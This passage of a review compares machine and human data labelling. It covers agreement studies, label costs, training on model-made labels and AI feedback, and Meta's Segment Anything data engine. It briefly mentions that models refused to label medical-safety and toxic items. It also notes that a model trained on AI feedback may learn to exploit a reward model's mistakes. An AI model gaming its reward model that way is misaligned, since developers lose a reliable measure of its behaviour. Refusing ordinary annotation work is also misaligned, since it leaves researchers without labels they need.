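In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) found that agreement between machine and human labels varied widely from task to task. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, on 20 sets of language tasks that people had already labelled. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on one test of whether a chatbot had followed instructions, but 0.58 on a harder version designed to mislead the judge. When it judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, its kappa was 0.72, almost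 the same as the 0.74 that a typical individual reached when compared with the pooled human judgement. On a set of questions about conversations between people, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.05 and a typical individual's was 0.58.

Agreement was lowest on medical safety and toxic conversations, with kappas near or below zero. This was partly because models often refused to give a label or gave an explanation instead, and the researchers replaced each missing answer with a random one. That is a fair test of whether a model was useful as an annotator, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without its safety training. Where people had given scores on a scale, all the models matched non-experts better than experts. The researchers tentatively suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features of a text.

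#### Rules that fit in the instructions

The strongest recent result for models comes from a task with clear definitions. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt what "they" meant in 174 Reddit comments. The word could refer to a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one particular person. Several of the models were recent, and the best was Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

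| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best individual person | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, with web search | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.6% |
| GPT-5, best version | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with web search | 91.7% |
| Majority vote of 48 students and self-described language experts | 86.2% |
| Students recruited locally, average | 80.8% |
| Crowd workers who described themselves as language experts, average | 68.5% |

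Each person labelled only 48 comments, so the gap between the best person and Kimi K3 is less than one comment. The models did worse on the comments that person labelled, and the best model scored 89.9%. At least one person in 73 was therefore better than the models, but someone hiring annotators would have trouble identifying that person in advance. The crowd workers who claimed expertise in English did no better than those who didn't.

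Hartmann wrote the gold labels, and a linguist colleague who checked them agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83. The study left out truly ambiguous comments, so the task was easier than real work in that respect.

Some of the human mistakes were useful because they showed Hartmann that the categories needed revising. The instructions said that "everyone" and "no one" count as plural, which fits badly with their definition of the unspecified singular. The models followed the rule, but many people followed the definition instead and lost points. Accepting those people's answers on the three affected comments would raise the average of the better human annotators only from 78.5% to 79.7%, so the flaw doesn't explain the models' lead.

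The test also gives some idea of how quickly models have improved. GPT-3 could not do the task when Hartmann tried it in 2022, and a Claude Sonnet model passed 80% on the earlier data only in late 2024. While Hartmann was writing the paper, newer models kept replacing people in the top ten.

#### Subjective labels

Evaluative language is a harder case because trained people often disagree about it. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing a feeling, a judgement of someone's behaviour or an assessment of a thing. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose assessment and another chose judgement. A senior linguist labelled 440 of the sentences, and those labels served as the gold standard.

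All three models in the study, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and Mistral Large, agreed with the linguist more than the students did on each kind of evaluation. For feelings, the models' agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.47 on a scale similar to kappa, against 0.25 for the students. The comparison is slightly uneven because the students' figure also includes their disagreements with each other. Even the best score was low. The models found only about a fifth of the sentences that judged behaviour, and labelled many of the rest as feelings. The researchers concluded that neither the students' labels nor the models' were reliable enough to train a classifier.

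With so much disagreement, it isn't clear that one linguist's reading should count as correct. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, reviewed twelve early studies and found that ten assumed a single correct label for each text. The other two compared models with the whole range of human opinion, and neither found the models ready to replace human annotators.

Pavlovic and Poesio then asked gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate how people would split on whether a message was offensive, abusive or sexist. In one collection, all five human annotators had agreed on only 42% of the tweets. The model tended to predict an 80-20 split, in one direction or the other, whatever the message. When the researchers wrote the prompt for a set of Arabic posts in Arabic, the model predicted that most people would find every post sexist, which it did not do when the prompt was in English.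 Newer models may well do better, but measuring accuracy against majority labels would not reveal this kind of failure.

#### Fine detail and less common languages

People keep a clearer advantage when they have to mark exactly where something occurs. In the Apple study *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B find and rate mistakes in translations. The three open models ran with reasoning switched off or set low.

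Using one of the study's scoring methods, the researchers compared agreement in 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Gemini, which did best of the four models, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20. All four models were poor at finding minor errors, which matter more as translation systems improve and make fewer serious ones. When the models gave the position of an error as character numbers, at least 80% of the positions were wrong, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead.

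The most striking failure involved Egyptian Arabic, where about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The instructions required a score of zero for any translation in the wrong variety. People followed this rule consistently, but the models gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. A company that relied on the models' labels could have concluded that its Egyptian Arabic system worked well.

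The human labelers were often unreliable too. On most language pairs their agreement was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. On translations into Hindi and Thai it was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed much more with one round of human labels than with the other. The researchers took this as a sign that something had gone wrong in one of the rounds. A model can help find such problems even if its own labels aren't good enough to keep.

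Agreement between a model and people can also vary within a single task. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked transcripts of spoken stories for 17 elements, such as a character's goal or the outcome of an episode. DeepSeek-R1's overall kappa with two trained annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.87 between the annotators themselves. The model was almost perfect at identifying mentions of time. Its lowest kappa, 0.56, was for mentions of place, on which the three other models in the study all scored at least 0.79. It also had trouble with attempts, with a kappa of 0.63. This element required it to distinguish, for example, a dog that is grabbing sausages from one that wants them or already has them. The annotators also agreed with each other least on attempts, with a kappa of 0.73.

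### What a label costs

Models are usually far cheaper than people, but the saving depends on the model and how researchers use it. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more useful comparisons. Annotators read sentences from German restaurant reviews and recorded what each said about aspects such as food, service and price, and whether the opinion was positive. Three crowd workers labelled each sentence, at a combined cost of about £0.41 per sentence (roughly $0.53 at $1.30 to the pound).

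The machine labels came from Gemma 3 27B, an open model that researchers can run on their own hardware. The researchers allowed 10,000 tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less) per sentence. Most of that is overhead, because the model's instructions included 30 worked examples and it labelled every sentence five times. Running such a model costs at most $0.25 per million tokens, or $0.0025 per sentence, which is about 1/200 of the cost of the three crowd workers.

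GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, charged $21 per million tokens it read and $168 per million it wrote. With about 9,000 tokens read and 1,000 written, the cost comes to $0.36 a sentence. For a million sentences, the three options would cost:

| Annotator | Cost of labelling a million sentences |
|---|---|
| Three crowd workers per sentence | about $530,000 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about $360,000 |
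| Gemma 3 27B, self-hosted | at most $2,500 |

A single crowd worker's label cost about $0.18, half as much as one from GPT-5.2 Pro. Machine labels are therefore not always cheaper, although few projects would need the most expensive model with so long a prompt. Donhauser and colleagues calculated the price of GPT-5.2 Pro's labels but did not test the model, so they can't say whether its labels would have been worth the extra money.

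Running a model oneself can cost more than using one over the internet. Zhao and colleagues paid ¥0.66, less than ten US cents, to have DeepSeek-R1 label 64 stories online. A much smaller model on a rented graphics processor took 38 hours and cost ¥50.61, about 77 times as much. Its labels were also much worse, with a kappa of 0.53.

The price of human labels also varies, and a low price can mislead. Hartmann paid crowd workers about $0.41 a label, against $0.69 for local students, but discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 crowd workers in the cost calculation because their work was so poor. This raised the cost of each usable crowd label to $0.93. Hartmann declined to put a price on the models' labels, arguing that AI companies sell access at a loss and that the price leaves out environmental costs. If they do sell at a loss, forecasts of the price of machine labels need to allow for the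 subsidy ending.

Once a model can label data cheaply, most of the remaining work is checking the labels. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label all 414 stories in their collection, which took three hours and cost less than ¥5. People then spent 21 hours checking the results. Labelling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 69 hours, so the model saved 65% of the time. Instant labelling would have raised the saving only to 70%. To save much more, the researchers would have to check fewer stories, and they could do that safely only if they knew where the model was likely to be wrong.

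The accuracy and price of labels are not enough to determine how useful they are for training. These tests evaluate the labels, not the models trained on them. Two equally accurate sets of labels can produce very different models if the mistakes are random in one set and systematic in the other.

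## Experiments that train models on machine labels

A more direct way to evaluate machine labels is to train two models the same way, one on labels from people and one on labels from a model, and give both the same test. The result reflects how much harm the wrong labels do, not only how many there are.

Experiments that compare machine labels with human ones can hold either the number of labels or the budget equal, and the outcome depends on which. Experiments with equal numbers of labels measure how useful each label is. With equal budgets, the cheaper annotator can supply more labels, so a model that costs a fiftieth as much per label can supply fifty times as many. People say that machine labels "match" human ones in both cases, although a model can easily do worse than humans with equal numbers of labels and better with equal budgets.

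### Noisy Student

The best-known early success was in image recognition. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used a Google model to label photographs for training its successor. Their method had four steps.

1. They trained a teacher on ImageNet's human-labelled photographs. It classified 85.0% of the test photographs correctly.
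2. They took about 300 million photographs from another collection, ignored the labels that came with them, and kept those that a small model could classify with some confidence. This left 81 million different photographs, some of which they duplicated so that every category had the same number. The teacher labelled them all.
3. They trained a larger student on the human-labelled and machine-labelled photographs together.
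4. They made the student the new teacher and repeated the process.

The student scored 87.6% after one round, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three. The same large network scored 85.5% when trained on the human labels alone, so machine labels added 2.9 percentage points, compared with half a point from using a larger network. On a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers tend to mislabel them, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

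The "noise" in the name refers to distorting the student's photographs and randomly switching off parts of its network during training. The teacher labelled clean photographs, and the student had to reproduce those labels despite the noise. This forces the student to give similar photographs the same label, much as in the theorem by Wei and colleagues. In a smaller experiment, where teacher and student were the same size, machine labels raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with the noise, but only to 84.3% without it.

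Nobody paid people to label the same photographs for comparison. The closest comparison is with Big Transfer, a model that learned from the same collection with its original, loosely matched labels and scored 87.5%. This comparison is rough because Big Transfer was a different and larger network. Noisy Student shows that a model's labels can help train a better model, but its first teacher learned from 1.28 million photographs that people had labelled. Training also took a lot of computing power, with the largest student running for six days on a cluster of 2,048 processor cores.

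### Text classifiers taught by language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could label text after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) had it label up to 5,120 examples for each of nine language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or writing a headline. They then trained smaller models, RoBERTa and PEGASUS, on either GPT-3's labels or the human labels that came with the datasets. They priced human labels at 11 cents per 50 tokens, based on Google's rates for crowd work, while GPT-3 labelled short texts for less than a cent each.

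On the sentiment task, $1.10 of GPT-3 labels trained a model as well as $27.50 of human labels, a saving of 96%. For headlines, $4.40 of GPT-3 labels was as effective as $70.40 of human labels, a saving of 94%. Across the nine tasks, the savings ranged from 50% to 96%.

In these results, it took more machine labels than human ones to reach the same performance. At the study's prices, $70.40 buys 640 human headlines, while $4.40 buys between 880 and 1,760 from GPT-3, depending on how many examples go in the prompt. Each machine label therefore improved performance less than a human one, but it cost between a 22nd and a 44th as much.

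The savings also applied only to small budgets. At low spending, GPT-3 labels led to better performance than human labels because a few dollars bought so many of them. As spending rose, performance with GPT-3 labels levelled off, and human labels eventually did better. This was partly because the experiment capped GPT-3 at 5,120 labelled examples, however much money was left. A company with millions of unlabelled sentences could keep gaining from more GPT-3 labels, at least until GPT-3's systematic errors prevented further improvement.

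GPT-3 may have had an unfair advantage, because the nine datasets were popular public ones that it could have seen in training. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, raised this objection and avoided the problem by using 14 classification tasks from published social science studies whose data sat in password-protected archives. GPT-4 labelled 1,000 texts for each task. The researchers trained small language models on those labels, on 1,000 human labels or on 250 human labels, and tested them all against other human labels. The median results for BERT, a widely used small model, were:

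| Labels used to train BERT | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 human | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 human | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 from GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

F1 combines recall, the share of relevant texts that a model finds, with precision, the share of its finds that are correct. With equal numbers of labels, BERT's F1 was slightly lower when it was trained on GPT-4's labels. The gap was larger for the other student models, at 0.10 for DistilBERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa. The BERT trained on GPT-4's labels found more of the relevant texts than the other version but raised more false alarms. That might suit someone searching for rare threats, but not someone estimating how common they are.

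The machine labels also depended on some human ones. For each task, Pangakis and Wolken used 250 human labels to check GPT-4's work and improve its instructions. Training BERT directly on 250 human labels gave an F1 of only 0.34, so a researcher with no more labels than that would do much better using them to test and instruct a teacher model.

#### Equal numbers and equal budgets

A 2026 experiment separates the quality of machine labels from their quantity. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, trained four small models to recognise tweets about specific security threats. Two cybersecurity specialists had labelled 1,497 of the training tweets. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, labelled another 11,451. The researchers also drew 1,497 of Llama's labels at random, so that they could compare equal numbers. Averaged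 over the four students, the scores on 400 other human-labelled tweets were:

| Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 1,497 machine | 0.916 |
| 11,451 machine | 0.929 |
| 1,497 human | 0.947 |
| 1,497 human and 11,451 machine | 0.938 |

Models trained on human labels scored about three points higher than models trained on the same number of machine labels. Using nearly eight times as many machine labels closed 40% of that gap. If each further eightfold increase raised performance by the same amount, machine labels would match human labels at roughly 230,000 tweets, but the teacher model's systematic errors may well keep performance below that level.

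A comparison at equal cost would look very different, because choosing the teacher and labelling all 11,451 tweets cost less than $0.70, which would buy six human labels at the crowd-work price used by Wang and colleagues. The differences are also small. The student with the widest gap gave about 12 more correct answers out of 400 when trained on human labels.

The test probably favoured the human labels somewhat. The researchers removed 103 tweets that the specialists had disagreed about from both the human training set and the test, but Llama had to label every tweet it received, including the unclear ones. According to Pavlovic and Poesio, an earlier study by Ding and colleagues found a smaller difference. Models trained on GPT labels did almost as well as models trained on the same number of human labels. Models trained on twice as many GPT labels did better, and this larger set cost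 a tenth as much as the human labels.

Machine labels have an extra advantage when they cover cases that people had no time to label. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compares two training sets for a system that retrieves relevant accounting regulations: 1,616 pairs approved by humans and 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. The human labels gave better results on regulations that had appeared in training, but the machine labels did better on new ones. In the more favourable of two setups, the right new regulation was among the system's top 15 suggestions 48% of the time with machine labels and 32% with human labels. There were only 25 new regulations, so the lead amounts to four of them, and the margins of error overlap.

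Detailed image labels have been harder to replace. In *Taurus* (2026), models trained on automatic labels to outline tissue in CT scans did much worse than models trained on human labels. An extra review of the labels helped on one dataset but not on another, where 13 of the 78 automatic labels had the scan's orientation wrong and the review tools could not fix them. Training on labels from the researchers' two better systems might narrow the gap, but they had not yet tried this. Meta has made a similar comparison for SAM 3 with everyday images.

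### AI feedback

Developers train chatbots partly on preferences, because choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback when people make the choices, and AI feedback when a model does.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A labelling model reads both, with instructions on what to look for, and chooses one. Its label can be a probability, such as a 70% chance that answer A is better. Because models often favour whichever answer comes first or second, developers may ask again with the order reversed and average the results.
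3. The developer trains a reward model on many such comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores two points more than B, for example, that probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions match the labels.
4. The final model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

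Either people or models can provide the labels in step 2 while the other steps stay the same, so the two sources of labels are easy to compare. But errors can grow in step 4, because the final model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

#### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to make a chatbot less harmful. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and fine-tuned another model on the rewrites. For the second stage, they wrote 16 principles for choosing between answers, such as picking the one a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. A model then compared pairs of answers using a principle drawn at random.

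This gave 182,831 machine-made comparisons about harmlessness. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human-made comparisons about helpfulness and trained one reward model on both. Crowd workers then talked to the chatbots and chose between their answers. At the same level of helpfulness, they rated the chatbots trained with AI feedback as less harmful than those trained on human feedback.

The human labels were at a disadvantage in this comparison because Anthropic had collected them earlier, when crowd workers tended to reward a chatbot for dodging sensitive questions. For the final test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have done better.

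But this handicap shows how machine labels could speed up research. When Anthropic changed its mind about evasive answers, it could rewrite the principles and have a model label everything again, without recruiting people for another round. Bai and colleagues developed the method partly to shorten this cycle. They also had to correct side effects. When they trained for too long, the chatbot began telling people who asked hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for."

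#### Human and AI feedback on the same answers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner comparison at Google. They had PaLM 2 Large label pairs of answers that people had already compared in existing datasets. They then trained two versions of a much smaller PaLM 2 model, one with each set of labels. People judged the models' answers, either by ranking them or by marking them as harmless or harmful.

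| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Final model, human labels | Final model, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

For summaries and helpful conversations, the final model's figure is how often people preferred it to the starting model, which had no feedback training. For harmless conversation, it is the share of answers that people considered harmless, which was 64% for the starting model. In direct comparisons with the human-trained model, people chose the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time, neither of which differs reliably from a tie. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and people tend to prefer longer ones. After a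 correction for length, people preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the starting model's 59% of the time, compared with 61% for the human-trained model's.

Human feedback did less well in the final models than the label tests suggested. Human labels produced more accurate reward models on all three tasks, but the final models were about equal on two tasks, and the model trained on AI labels was better on the third. In another experiment, which compared two sets of AI labels, the set that agreed more with people produced a less accurate reward model but a better final model. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers have to train the final model and have people judge it, because accuracy at the earlier stages is only a rough guide to its quality.

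The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, based on GPT-4's prices at the time. The labeling model also did not have to be stronger than the model being trained. In one experiment, a small model scored its own answers directly, with no separate reward model. People preferred the version trained on those scores to the original 66% of the time for helpfulness. This is an example of a model improving its own successor, although the researchers did not test whether the gains would continue over many rounds.

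### Adding a few human labels

The cheapest useful training set may mix human and machine labels. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested how few human labels such a set needs, using two tasks: checking claims against a text and answering questions about it. GPT-3.5 generated the claims or questions from human-written texts, as well as the answers, so the data was synthetic and not just machine-labelled. Keeping the training set the same size, they replaced human examples with synthetic ones and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each mixture.

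On almost all of the eight datasets, performance stayed nearly level until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then fell sharply as that share rose to 100%. In a set of 5,000 examples, replacing 125 synthetic ones with human ones reliably improved performance. The pattern held whether GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the synthetic examples. It also held when the researchers trained on some datasets and tested on others, so the student models weren't just learning the quirks of one human dataset.

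Ashok and May then estimated how many more synthetic examples would match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. The answer varied enormously:

| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples needed (median) | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (answering questions) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (checking claims) | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (answering questions) | 36,901 | 185 |

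For WANLI, a human example would be the better buy if it cost less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one, but for FEVER it would have to cost almost the same. The larger figures come from extending a fitted curve well beyond the data, and Ashok and May warn against taking them literally. They interpret these figures as a sign that human examples may contain something that synthetic ones lack in any quantity. They could not identify it, but the synthetic questions were longer than the human ones and copied more wording from the text.

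Combining human labels with a larger set of machine labels doesn't always improve on the human labels alone. In the cybersecurity experiment, the combined set gave better results than machine labels alone but worse results than the 1,497 human labels alone for three of the four students. Human labels made up only 12% of the combined set, so Llama's mistakes could outweigh them. Lee and colleagues also combined human and AI preferences for summaries and saw no improvement over human feedback alone.

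Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the model's bias instead of just mixing them with the machine labels. They have the model label the examples that people have already labelled, calculate how much the difference between the two sets of labels changes the training objective, and subtract that from the objective for the machine-labelled examples. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the model does so in 70%. The human-labelled pairs show this difference, and the correction can then be applied to a million pairs that no person has read. In their experiments on summaries and dialogue, this worked better than simple mixing and came close to training with clean labels for every example. Some of those tests had no human labels and used another model's judgements as the clean labels,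 which makes the result less convincing.

A full correction has a drawback when human labels are few, because it makes the training depend on a small and noisy sample. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, calculate how much bias to accept in exchange for less noise. If machine labels are plentiful, the best weight for the human labels is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where n is the number of human labels, B measures how far the teacher's systematic errors push the training in the wrong direction, and S is the variation in the human labels' effect that the machine labels cannot predict. A weight of 0 means relying on the machine labels, and a weight of 1 means correcting their bias in full. For example, if B² is 0.001 and S is 1, the best weight is 9% with 100 human labels, 50% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000.

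The formula also explains why human labels did better at large budgets in the GPT-3 experiment, since extra machine labels can't reduce the teacher's bias. With a more accurate teacher, human labels would overtake machine labels only at a larger budget. In a test with artificial bias, Frankel and colleagues found that training almost entirely on machine labels worked best when the teacher was accurate, and that a mixture worked best when it was biased. Their largest model had three billion parameters. Developers seem to use mixtures in practice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

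### Stronger teachers, friendly tests and hidden human labels

Most of these students were small, and most learned from a much stronger teacher. BERT has about 110 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-4's estimated size. Pangakis and Wolken found that their students' F1 scores were typically within 0.006 of GPT-4's, which helps a researcher who wants to classify six million tweets cheaply. Noisy Student and Google's self-scoring model are better evidence on whether machine labels can improve the best models, but they date from 2019 and 2023.

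The test can also favour machine labels if a model helped to write its answers. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) reports that students trained on GPT-4's labels for unhelpful patterns of thought beat a simple baseline by 33%, against 16% for students trained on the original expert labels. But each dataset had its own baseline, and a consistent annotator's labels are easier to learn whether or not they are right. A test can still favour machine labels if people wrote its answers after seeing a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 on a subjective task when the answers came from people working alone, and it scored significantly higher when they came from people who had seen a model's suggestions. A student that has inherited its teacher's biases could be overrated in the same way.

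The machine labels in these experiments usually depend on human labour too. Anthropic's chatbot began as a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and the Google models that supplied AI feedback had already learned to follow instructions. This dependence is easiest to measure when a company trains its own labeller. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a model that learns from human decisions to label videos for moderation. When trained on a fifth of the available human labels for one type of violation, the model could find 55.2% of the violating videos with half of its flags correct. With all the labels it found 63.0%, and its performance was still improving as labels were added. The researchers calculated that machine labelling could save at most 38.2% of the human work on that type of violation.

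## The Segment Anything production line, measured

The experiments in the last section mostly tested a single set of labels. A company that labels data for years can instead repeat a loop in which a model proposes labels, people or other models check them, and the company retrains the model on the result. Meta calls this a data engine, and its Segment Anything models are the best-documented example. Meta published three of them between 2023 and 2025, and for each it reported how long people spent on a label and how the model performed when trained on different mixtures of labels.

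### SAM: a billion masks in three stages

Many photographs on the web have captions, but hardly any have outlines of the objects in them. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes SAM, a model designed to outline whatever a user clicks on. SAM helped label its own training data.

Professional annotators clicked on an object in a web browser, and SAM proposed a mask in about 50 milliseconds. The annotators could then click again to add or exclude an area, or fix the edges with a brush and eraser. SAM was first trained on public datasets. Once there were enough new masks, the researchers retrained it on those alone, and they retrained it six times during this stage. The average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14, compared with 79 seconds for an outline in COCO. The annotators made 4.3 million masks on 120,000 photographs.

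Segment Anything attributes the faster pace to the improving model, but the annotators were also gaining practice. The instructions encouraged them to move on to the next photograph once a mask took more than 30 seconds, which kept the average time down. But masks per photograph rose from 20 to 44, so by the end annotators were outlining less obvious objects and still working faster.

Annotators had labelled the most prominent objects first, so small and obscure ones were scarce in the data. In the next stage, SAM masked the objects that a detector had found with high confidence, and people then outlined the ones that were missing. This added 5.9 million masks on 180,000 photographs, but the average time people spent on each mask went back up to 34 seconds because the model had already masked the easy objects.

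In the last stage, a program labelled 11 million photographs without human help. It evaluated masks partly by their overlap, the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together.

1. It placed a 32 by 32 grid of points over the photograph, as if someone had clicked on it 1,024 times. It also placed smaller grids over 20 overlapping close-ups, which brought the total to 3,072 points.
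2. SAM proposed up to three masks for each point, because a click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. This gave up to 9,216 candidates.
3. SAM estimated how much each mask would overlap the correct one, a skill it had learned from human-made masks. The program discarded masks with an estimate below 88%.
4. SAM gives every pixel a score for belonging to the object. The program drew each mask with a slightly stricter cut-off and a slightly looser one, and discarded it if the two versions overlapped by less than 95%.
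5. The program removed duplicates and masks that covered nearly the whole photograph, then cleaned up stray specks and small holes.

About 100 masks per photograph survived. The whole project produced 1.1 billion masks, and 99.1% of them came from this last stage.

SAM was filtering its own masks, which is usually a weak check, as the calculation in the theory section showed. Here, though, people had set the standard. SAM learned to estimate overlap from masks they had made, and the researchers chose the cut-offs using professional annotators' judgements of quality. The version of SAM that made the billion masks had trained only on the 10.2 million from the first two stages, so the automatic stage was a single round of self-training. Its success doesn't show that Meta could have repeated it many times.

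#### Checking the automatic masks

To audit the automatic masks, the researchers asked professional annotators to improve every mask in 500 randomly chosen photographs, about 50,000 masks in total. Of these, 94% overlapped their corrected versions by more than 90%, and 97% by more than 75%. In earlier studies, two people's outlines of the same object overlapped by 85% to 91%.

That comparison favors SAM. In the audit, people started from SAM's mask and used SAM to edit it. As the last section showed, people who see a model's answer first can give answers closer to it. The audit also covered only the masks SAM had proposed, not the objects it had missed.

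The training results are stronger evidence. Mintun and colleagues trained SAM on the labels from successive stages and tested it on 23 datasets from other projects. The labels from each stage improved the results, including those from the automatic stage. Training on the automatic masks alone lowered the average overlap score by only about half a percentage point compared with training on all the masks. Meta therefore left the human-made masks out of both SAM's final training and the released dataset.

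Gold labels from other projects have their own faults, as Nahum and colleagues found with text. On the LVIS dataset, another model trained on LVIS's labels scored 46.6 and SAM scored 44.7. But when people rated the two models' masks from 1 to 10, they rated SAM's higher. The researchers suspect that the other model had learned the dataset's quirks, such as never leaving a hole in a mask.

### Why 2,100 years of work is not 2,100 years saved

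At 14 seconds each, 1.1 billion masks would take about 4.3 million hours to make. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,100 years. At 34 seconds each, the time for less obvious objects, the same person would need about 5,200 years.

Meta saved less labour than 4.3 million hours, because nobody would have paid for that much. The largest earlier dataset of this kind had about 400 times fewer masks. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, 4.3 million hours would have cost $43 million, and most of that money would have been wasted, because SAM did about as well when trained on 1 million of the photographs as on all 11 million. It became much worse only at 100,000. A buyer paying by the hour would have stopped long before a billion masks. Meta could keep going because, once SAM was good enough, each additional mask took only a little computing.

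A better measure of the saving would compare the human work in the project with the work people would otherwise have done. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the human work:

| Stage | Masks | Human time per mask | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People click, with SAM's help | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 17,000 to 41,000 hours |
| People add what the model missed | 5.9 million | 34 seconds | 56,000 hours |
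| SAM works alone | about 1.1 billion | none | none |

People therefore spent between 72,000 and 96,000 hours making masks for SAM. COCO has a quarter as many outlines as people made for SAM, and they took about 55,000 hours at 79 seconds each. The masks people made for SAM took less than half as much labour each as COCO's outlines, but Meta used more labour in total.

Even with SAM's help, it would take people a long time to outline everything. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024), which presents a rival method, puts the time to label one photograph fully at more than 30 minutes. At 14 seconds per mask, a photograph with exactly 100 masks would take about 23 minutes.

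By the end of the project, labels no longer seemed to be the bottleneck for this task. Training on ten times as many photographs made little difference, and the largest version of the model was only slightly better than the next largest. Meta's later projects took on new tasks that needed kinds of labels SAM couldn't supply.

### SAM 2: following objects through video

To label an object in a video, someone has to provide a mask for every frame in which it appears. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, began by having people use SAM on each frame separately. They then trained a model that could carry a mask from one frame to the next, so that people had to step in only when it went wrong. In the final phase, people could correct the model with a click or two, without redrawing the mask. The researchers compared the three methods in a controlled experiment:

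| Method | Time per frame | Frames that people edited | Clicks per edited frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM on every frame | 37.8 seconds | 100% | 4.8 |
| Model carries masks forward, people redraw | 7.4 seconds | 23% | 3.6 |
| Model carries masks forward, people click | 4.5 seconds | 19% | 2.7 |

The average video lasted 14 seconds, and annotators worked at six frames a second. For an object visible throughout, annotation time would fall from 53 minutes to just over 6. Quality held up fairly well. With the fastest method, 89% of all masks and 73% of those for small objects overlapped the frame-by-frame versions by more than 75%. Ravi and colleagues still used the slow method for their test videos, so that the correct answers would not reflect SAM 2's biases.

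SAM 2 also picked out objects by itself, and people accepted or rejected the results. These automatic labels made up 70% of the 642,600 tracked objects in the dataset, but they improved the model only slightly. On Meta's own test, adding the labels from the third phase raised the score from 58.8 to 62.5, and adding the automatic ones raised it to 63.2. The researchers trained the released model without the automatic labels.

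A related experiment suggests why the automatic labels helped so little. When the researchers trained on the 50,000 objects that had needed the most correction, the model scored 66.2 on the same test, compared with 63.7 for 50,000 chosen at random and 69.9 for all 190,000. The model learns more from a label it would have got wrong, and people tend to accept automatic labels when the model was right. On still images, however, the random selection did slightly better.

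### SAM 3: models that check the labels

SAM and SAM 2 can outline an object without identifying it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. The user types a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and the model has to outline every matching object in a photograph or video, or nothing if there is no match.

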